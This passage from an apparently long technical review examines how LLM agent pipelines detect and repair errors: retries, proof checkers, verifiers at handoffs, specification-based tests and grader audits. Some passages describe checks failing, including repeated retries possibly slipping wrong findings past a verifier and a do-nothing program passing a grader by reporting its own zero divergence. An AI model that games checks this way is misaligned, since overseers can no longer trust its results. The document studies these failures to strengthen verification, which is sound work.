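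A perfect detector would not have improved accuracy much. Spending the same 540 retries only on wrong answers would have gained about 66 questions, or five percentage points. Retrying all 952 wrong answers would have gained about 117. Both estimates assume that the wrong answers the checker missed are as easy to repair as those it flagged. Doubling the repair rate with the same detector would also have gained about 66 questions.

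Hegde attributes the low repair rate to wrong solutions having too little correct work to keep. Only about 16% of wrong solutions in the training data had correct steps followed by a false equation. Repairing the others, Hegde argues, amounts to a new attempt at a problem the model has just failed. The 16% figure probably understates how much work was worth keeping, because it excludes solutions that were correct but stopped one step too early. Telling the model how its solution had failed raised the repair rate on the training failures from 15.1% to 18.5%.

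These rates come from a weak 2023 model, and more recent figures are better. In Tanveer's olympiad test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed and revised its own solutions. The published counts imply that, among the answers it flagged, it repaired nine of the 41 wrong ones (22%) and spoiled three of the 18 right ones (17%). The break-even precision was about 43%, well below the reviewer's 69%.

### Repair against fresh attempts in formal proof

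With a proof checker such as the one in the programming language Lean, *f* is effectively zero, so an experiment can isolate the effect of what the model sees on a retry. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, took one failed proof for each problem in a hard set and gave the model four attempts with each of several prompts. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised for proofs.

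| What the prompt adds to the problem | Qwen: solved of 167 | DeepSeek: solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct, complete proof | 45 | 34 |
| The instruction and a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Both, with the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Both, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Both, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
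| Both, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Each model solved roughly half as many problems when shown its own failed proof. A failed proof of another theorem did not cause this drop, so the extra text alone does not explain it. Qwen reproduced its failed proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek in 60.8%. Both rates were below 2% when the prompt contained another theorem's proof instead. Li and Li caution that copying may accompany the lower success rate without causing it.

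The error message made repair work for Qwen but not for DeepSeek. Its content mattered, because Qwen solved only 27 problems when given a message of similar type and length from a different problem. Most of the benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language. On those, the correct message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. The old syntax was in effect a false premise about the task, which the error message corrected.

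Even so, repair with the right message did not beat starting again. Li and Li also let each model repair its work repeatedly, with up to 64 attempts on 11 problems. Qwen's repairs succeeded in 44.5% of runs, compared with 62.8% for fresh attempts, a gap that could be due to chance. DeepSeek's repairs succeeded in 24.5%, compared with 75.3% for fresh attempts. Repairs also used much longer prompts, with Qwen's averaging about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

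The result may not extend to stronger agents. The models rarely solved these problems, and the prompts contained raw failed proofs rather than edited notes. Li and Li cite another 2026 study in which refinement beat repeated fresh attempts, using frontier models that could search a library of theorems and manage what they kept from earlier work. Li and Li's own evidence best supports discarding the failed proof before trying again.

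### How many rounds of review to allow

Feedback helps more when the model can search for new information. In PANINI-DR, a system built by Turali and colleagues, one agent splits a question into subquestions and others search for the answers. A verifier checks each proposed answer against its cited sources before later steps can use it. One question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. An agent that mistook Ronald Reagan for the president at the time could find his wife's correct birth date and calculate her age correctly, but still give the wrong answer. The verifier can catch the mistake at the first subquestion, because Reagan was not in office on the date of the signing.

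After a rejection, the searching agent receives the objection and can look for more evidence. Turali and colleagues varied how many times it could do so for each subquestion and tested the system on 150 questions:

| Retries allowed | Questions answered correctly | Findings recorded with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 128 of 773 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 27 of 636 |
| 5 | 73.3% | 2 of 666 |
| 10 | 66.0% | 0 of 673 |

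With ten retries, none of the recorded findings carried a warning, yet the system answered 11 fewer questions correctly than with five. Repeated retries may eventually get wrong findings past the verifier, which would explain the drop, but Turali and colleagues did not test this. Each row of the results table comes from a single run. Three runs with the limit at five gave 110, 107 and 110 correct answers, so a fall to 99 looks larger than ordinary variation, but confirming this would require repeated runs with the limit at ten.

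Many of the retries changed the answer or its sources. With the limit at five, the verifier accepted 101 proposals that followed an earlier rejection. Forty had a new answer, and another 37 supported an earlier answer with different sources. Without the verifier and source checks, accuracy was 57.3%. Some of the benefit comes from extra computation, since the version with checks typically used more than twice as many prompt tokens. But extra computation alone was not enough for SLEUTH, which scored 64.7% with a vote among eight runs, even though they used slightly more computation per question than PANINI-DR.

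### Remembering a failure without understanding it

A record of the last failure helps only if it identifies the cause. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongPuzzleBench*, tested this with agents that play puzzle games by reading the screen and clicking. In one game, screws hold boards in place, and the player removes the boards by moving the screws into a few free holes. A screw that moves without releasing a board uses up a hole, and once the holes are full the level is lost. The game shows no message when this happens, and further clicks have no effect.

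The researchers returned GPT-5.6-Sol to 24 lost game positions and let it continue. It usually assumed that its clicks had missed, and it restarted or otherwise recovered in only eight cases. When the researchers added one sentence correctly stating that the board required recovery, the model recovered in 23 cases, but none of those runs went on to finish the level. The restarts corrected one mistake but not the one that had caused it, like the new plans in failed agent runs that left a false belief in place.

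In a further test, the agent restarted each failed level with no memory of its previous attempt, with the full history, or with its own summary of the failure. Across the three conditions, 79% of the retries ended in the same dead end as before, and none completed the level. Repeating the test with two other models also produced no successes.

In all 24 summaries, the agent attributed the failure to missed clicks or missing observations. None of the summaries identified the shortage of free holes or proposed a different plan, and 15 included instructions for the next attempt to resume the failed plan. The agent's false premise was that any move that looked like progress was safe, and its notes passed this premise on to the next attempt.

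Across all the games, giving GPT-5.6-Sol a card explaining the rules raised the share of rules it could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. Retrying does sometimes work for a stronger model. On a later level of the screw game, GPT-6-Astra, which could also write and run code, reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and finished on the eighth. A human player changed the opening after one failure and finished on the third attempt, though this compares only one run by the model with one by a human.

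### Which retries change the premise

A new attempt can escape a false premise if something in its input contradicts the premise, or if the model sometimes reads the task differently. In the furniture pipeline, this depends on which stage runs again and what it receives:

| Retry | Miscopied 83 | Wrong fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| The computing stage runs again | Stays, because 83 is its input | Stays |
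| The writing stage repairs its note | Stays | Stays |
| The extraction stage starts afresh | Probably goes, since a slip rarely recurs | Stays if the model reads the phrase the same way |
| The extraction stage is told to recheck the profit figure | Very likely goes | Stays, because the 2024 profit is copied correctly |
| The extraction stage is told that the fiscal year ends in June | Probably goes, since it copies the figures again | Very likely goes |

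Retrying from scratch is a good first response to random slips. When an error comes from a wrong assumption, the retry needs feedback that identifies the assumption, so a person or some part of the system has to notice it first. If an analyst typed the wrong year, for example, rerunning the pipeline won't help unless the system asks which year they meant.

A retry can repeat an action that has already succeeded. For example, an agent that sends a payment and then gets a timeout may not know that the payment went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated such faults in two office tasks, setting up a customer account and recording an invoice, with Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. At the highest fault rate, agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on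 the other. This fell to 20% on both tasks when the software first checked whether the action had already taken effect. In a separate comparison, agents completed about 80% of tasks with the check and no retries, and about 72% with the check before a retry. In this small simulation, the check accounted for the improvement and the retry added nothing measurable.

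## Checks that use outside evidence

An agent that looks up whether a payment went through learns something it could not learn by rereading its own messages. An annual report helps a critic in the same way. Suppose the furniture pipeline produces the same note in two cases, one where the company earned 83 and one where it earned 63. A critic that sees only the note is equally likely to reject it in both cases, and a stricter critic rejects it more often in both. The two annual reports differ, so a critic that reads them can approve the note in one case and reject it in the other.

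The new information should also come from a source other than the model that did the work. Hegde's changed-numbers test produces a new answer to compare, but it comes from the same model, which can repeat its mistake.

Outside checks differ in what they compare, and each takes something for granted:

| Comparison | In the furniture pipeline | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a source | Look up the 83 in the annual report | The report is right |
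| Belief with the state of the world | Look up whether the file is the company's latest annual report | The lookup covers the right company |
| Program with tests | Run the margin calculation on figures with a known margin | The expected answers are right |
| Work with the original request | Compare the year in the note with "last fiscal year" and the June year-end | The analyst typed what they meant |

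Of these checks, only the comparison with the request directly addresses the error in the wrong-year note.

### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar tested where in a pipeline to compare output with a source. They ran three versions of their four-stage financial pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same 346 planted errors. The first had no checks, the second had one check after the last stage, and the third had a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a program that compared numbers with reference values and allowed a 2% difference. At a handoff, it marked each wrong figure and gave the next stage a replacement.

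| | No check | One check at the end | A check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the experiment's design accounts for part of the gap. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, because no stage came after it. The 2.3-point difference between using it and having no check is therefore presumably ordinary variation between runs. This means the experiment compares a pipeline that receives corrections with one that does not. In a fairer comparison, the end check would send flagged reports back to the extraction stage. It would have had many to send back, because in the earlier experiment a similar program still flagged 67.1% of the errors in finished reports.

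The checks were also given the correct figures. A real pipeline would have to find each figure in a long filing, and could read the wrong line or year.

### Escape rates

Singh and Pawar call the share of errors that a check fails to flag its escape rate, and they multiply the rates to predict how many errors survive:

P(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ₋₁

where *n* is the number of stages. The three measured rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which gives 10.6%. The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the difference to numbers that changed format between stages, such as "$71.2 billion" and "71.2B".

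Another explanation is that the checks missed the same errors. The formula assumes that each check misses errors independently of the others, but all three flagged only 76.9% of the errors, compared with 75.4% for the first alone. The remaining 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Some of these errors never reached the final report because later stages drop some figures. In the version without checks, the share of errors remaining fell from 96.8% to 60.7%. If the undetected errors dropped out at the same rate, 14.5% would remain, which is close to the measured 16.2%.

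The 89.3% rate also makes the last handoff look worse than it was, because it counts errors that were no longer in the text by then. The last column below assumes that a check flagged only figures still in the text.

| Handoff | Altered figures still in the text | Errors flagged | Escape rate | Flagged, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction to analysis | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 78% |
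| Analysis to writing | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 74% |
| Writing to review | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 43% |

Detection still falls sharply once the figures are rewritten as prose, as it did for a judge without sources. Singh and Pawar's advice still holds after the correction. They recommend that a developer who can run only one check put it at the first handoff, where figures are easy to look up. They also recommend checking anything an agent is about to write to long-term memory, since every later agent that reads the memory will inherit any error in it.

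### Checking an action before it runs

Before an agent's computer command runs, a program can check that the tool exists, that the command is well formed and that the installed version accepts its options. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for syntax and for the tool's existence caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from options that the checker failed to find in a tool's help text.

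Althoubi also tested edits to program files. An edit that replaces "lines 40 to 52" is only safe if the file has not changed since the agent read it. When the lines had shifted by one, these edits damaged 99.1% of the files and raised no error. Edits that had to quote the code to be replaced, and match it exactly, failed visibly instead. The quotation checks that the file still contains the code the agent expects. A pipeline could use the same idea when passing data between stages, by sending "operating profit, fiscal 2025: 63" rather than just 63, so that later stages have the year the figure belongs to.

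The checker does not judge whether an action is the right one. A valid command to delete the wrong folder passes.

### Controls that could have reached past failures

Wang and colleagues examined which controls could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs, where contradicting evidence usually went unused. For each run, Claude listed every control that would have had access to the error and could have acted on it, then picked the most direct one.

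| Control | Failures within reach | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract: goal and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
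| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures are judgements about old records, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reran the agents with a control in place. Verifiers may also miss errors they have access to. TeamBench's verifiers had most of the evidence they needed but still approved about half of the failed submissions they judged. We also can't tell from a sample of failures how many good runs each control would have stopped.

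The ranking is more useful for deciding what a check should read. A task contract is the natural defence against premise-level errors. If the furniture pipeline began by writing down "fiscal year ended June 2025" and the analyst approved it, every later stage could check the year against that entry. Fabrications are the reason source records were most often the most direct control. A rule against storing any claim without a source would have kept out the remark about tighter cost control.

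### Retrieved evidence for one agent

Giving every agent the sources adds tokens to every call. Yu and colleagues gave them to only one agent, which they chose using REPA, their model for estimating how errors travel through a workflow. A keyword search found passages relevant to the question. Averaged over three Qwen models, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval, and token use rose by 16%.

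Supplying one chosen agent was also more accurate than supplying the agents at the start of the workflow, and used fewer tokens. It used 55–60% of the tokens that supplying every agent did. Compared with supplying every agent, its accuracy was two points lower with Qwen3.5-9B, more than two points lower with the older Qwen2.5-14B, and four points higher with the 122B model.

The inputs in this experiment contained no planted errors, so the gain shows that evidence helped the agents answer questions, but only indirectly suggests that it would help them catch mistakes. The experiment also didn't test giving the passages to a randomly chosen agent, so much of the 19-point gain might come from having them anywhere in the workflow.

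### Tests written from a specification

A passing test is outside evidence only if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the program being tested. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied the information given to the test writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 small programs from short task descriptions, and 30 of the programs had bugs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests under several conditions. The specification listed rules missing from the task description, such as how to handle invalid input.

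| What the test writer received | Buggy programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The task description | 0 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The same, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The same, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Most of the difference in results came from the content of the specification, and writing more tests or planning them carefully helped little. In one task, for example, programs had to keep a number between a lower and an upper limit. Tests written with the edge-case instruction caught a missing check for reversed limits in only two of six programs. Tests written from the rule list, which named that case, caught it in all six.

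The model that wrote the programs saw only the task description, so the specification added rules that the pipeline had lacked. A developer could have gained some of the same benefit by putting those rules in the description. The method also did not help on eight algorithmic tasks, where the models' 45 valid programs contained no bugs.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested whether a separate test writer helps when both the builder and the test writer have the specification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. Separate sessions then wrote tests without seeing the builder's conversation. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

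| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A new Claude session, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| A new Claude session, with the specification and the code | 93.7% |
| A new Claude session, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% |

The gain from 85.1% to 95.4% is statistically significant but is based on few faults. The new session did better on eleven, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder, but comparing only one pair of models cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in skill.

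The rules that the builder failed to test tended to be ones it had followed correctly. For example, its payment service used a key to prevent double charges and tied that key to the user, as the specification required. When a planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, all of the builder's tests still passed. For two faults of this kind, the builder's tests caught none in ten chances, and the new session's tests caught six.

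Working from the specification alone also led the test writer to ask about things that were unclear, and this benefit matters more for false premises. In 91.1% of runs, the test writer raised at least one question that the specification left open. Sion and April had left five points unclear on purpose. The new Claude session often asked about two of them, and the builder never did. In the furniture pipeline, a session that had to write down the expected year before seeing the note might ask which year the analyst meant.

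### Tests that repeat a misreading

Sion and April argue that if a model misreads the specification and then writes both the program and the tests, both will be wrong and the program will still pass. They did not observe this failure, because the builder's final programs were correct in all 15 runs.

In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks, programs had to write a length of time in words, and the specification said to leave out units that were zero. The test writer without the specification expected "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h". After testing and repair, none of the programs in that condition was correct, whereas all of them were correct when the tests came from the specification. Writing tests in a new session does not always prevent this kind of assumption. In another task, three separately written sets of tests all required an error message for an input that the specification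 did not cover.

Haeri and Ghelichi also damaged specifications on purpose. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 of the 30 buggy programs instead of all 30. A developer who did not know about the missing rules would see 24 faulty programs pass every test, although Haeri and Ghelichi argue that nothing fails silently here because the remaining tests are still accurate. When the researchers added a false rule that made a bug count as correct behavior, 15 of 87 tests became wrong, but the tests still caught all 30 buggy programs because the correct rule was still in the list. Replacing the correct rule with the false one would be a harder test and a closer match to a false premise.

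The missing rule is often about security. In 48% of the insecure programs that Bai and colleagues confirmed, the agent had left out a safeguard altogether. One of the programs still passed outside text to the operating system as a command, but the available tests used only harmless inputs.

A failing test is also ambiguous, because it can have several causes that each need a different repair. The grading instructions in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) distinguish four: the test writer misread a sentence, the specification is unclear, the specification contradicts the intended behaviour, or the test never ran properly.

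### Wrong sources and reference answers

A critic that checks a note against a source containing a false figure will approve that figure and reject the true one. Yu and colleagues found similar harm when they gave every agent altered passages.

Reference answers written by experts can be wrong too. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents repair or rebuild scientific and industrial software and graded the results with hidden programs. Their audit found 28 defects in the graders, of which 24 made them reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

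Some defects were found because separate solutions agreed with each other but not with the reference. For example, three models produced identical currency figures, and the reference included a scale factor that the specification never mentioned. In another case, the reference software broke a timing rule in the specification. Testing the grader against that software could not reveal the mistake, because the expected answers came from the same software. Agreement between models is a reason to recheck the reference, but not to overrule it. In one case, four solutions agreed on an area, but the reference was right. The solutions and the reference used different conventions for measuring a shape that crossed itself.

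One of the wrong acceptances came from trusting a figure supplied by the program under test. The task was to simulate fluid flow, and a measure called divergence should have been close to zero. A 134-line program that simulated nothing reported a divergence of zero and passed. The grader should have computed the divergence itself from the program's output, because a figure reported by the work being checked is not outside evidence, even when a program checks it.

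### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Proof checkers such as Lean are the strongest of these checks. But a person or a model must first translate the theorem from ordinary language into Lean, and the checker cannot verify that the translation is faithful.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a set of numbers that is bounded and includes its edges) reaches a maximum. This means there is one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. If a translation into Lean reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", it says only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. That is trivially true, since each point can be compared with itself. Lean would certify a one-line proof of it, but the proof would have nothing to do with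 maxima. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

Some translation mistakes make a theorem false, which becomes apparent when nobody can prove it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 such problems in a widely used benchmark. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous because the proof still succeeds.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could confirm the fault, such as a statement with a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other. The counts include copies of the same problem, so they are not error rates.

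The original problem can also be wrong, and a faithful translation will preserve the mistake. One problem in the audit concerns whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. It defines *u* = *y* − 2*x* and gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. But *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 solve the equation and give √3 on the left, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The problem's author had swapped *x* and *u*.

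A translator can also correct an error that the check was supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Often the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean could not process the statement as written, so the translating model repaired it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Similarly, a model that prepared the furniture note for checking could correct a wrong figure before the note was checked.

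According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified entries. A member of the Lean community then examined one book, for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements as done, and could not find a target statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other models.

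Even so, a proof checker greatly reduces what a person has to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, while the theorem takes one sentence to state. A mathematician only has to confirm that sentence and the definitions behind it, because the checker verifies the rest.

Tests can catch some misstated claims that a proof misses. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what 110 programs should do, and 106 matched an expert's. In some attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description that was too weak or wrong, and the proof tool still accepted the program. Tests with known answers exposed the fault.

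### Costs and false alarms

Singh and Pawar's number-matching checks added about 0.9 seconds per run, and only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Corrections were less reliable. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next stage removed the wrong figure but did not insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

The reports' quality score fell from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with checks at every handoff. Most of that drop may be due to chance, since the version with no checks scored 4.16 even though the same process produced its reports and those with the end check. The judge also scored only internal consistency, not whether a report's numbers were right.

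False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Althoubi's checker can ignore one ambiguous type of option, which reduces false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands. None of the planted errors used that type, so the test could not measure whether ignoring it reduces detection. Four in five commands in the benchmark were invalid. If only 5% of a real agent's commands were invalid, 1,000 commands would produce about 48 correct warnings and 67 false alarms, at the same detection rate and the 7.0% false alarm rate. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when the tool does not exist or the syntax is broken, and warning about doubtful options.

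In Sion and April's study, writing tests by working from the specification first and then the code took a median of 126,000 extra tokens per run, and only 0.7% of the resulting tests were wrong. Even so, a release rule that required every test to pass blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Under such a rule, a single wrong test can block a correct program, and if 0.7% of tests are wrong independently, a set of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one.

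The first count had been 14 of 15, because the software that ran the tests failed every test of one common type. When the builder received a batch of these failures during the study, it left its program unchanged and replied that the tests had run without their inputs. Sion and April recommend showing a person which tests the builder disputes and why, rather than only that the program is blocked.
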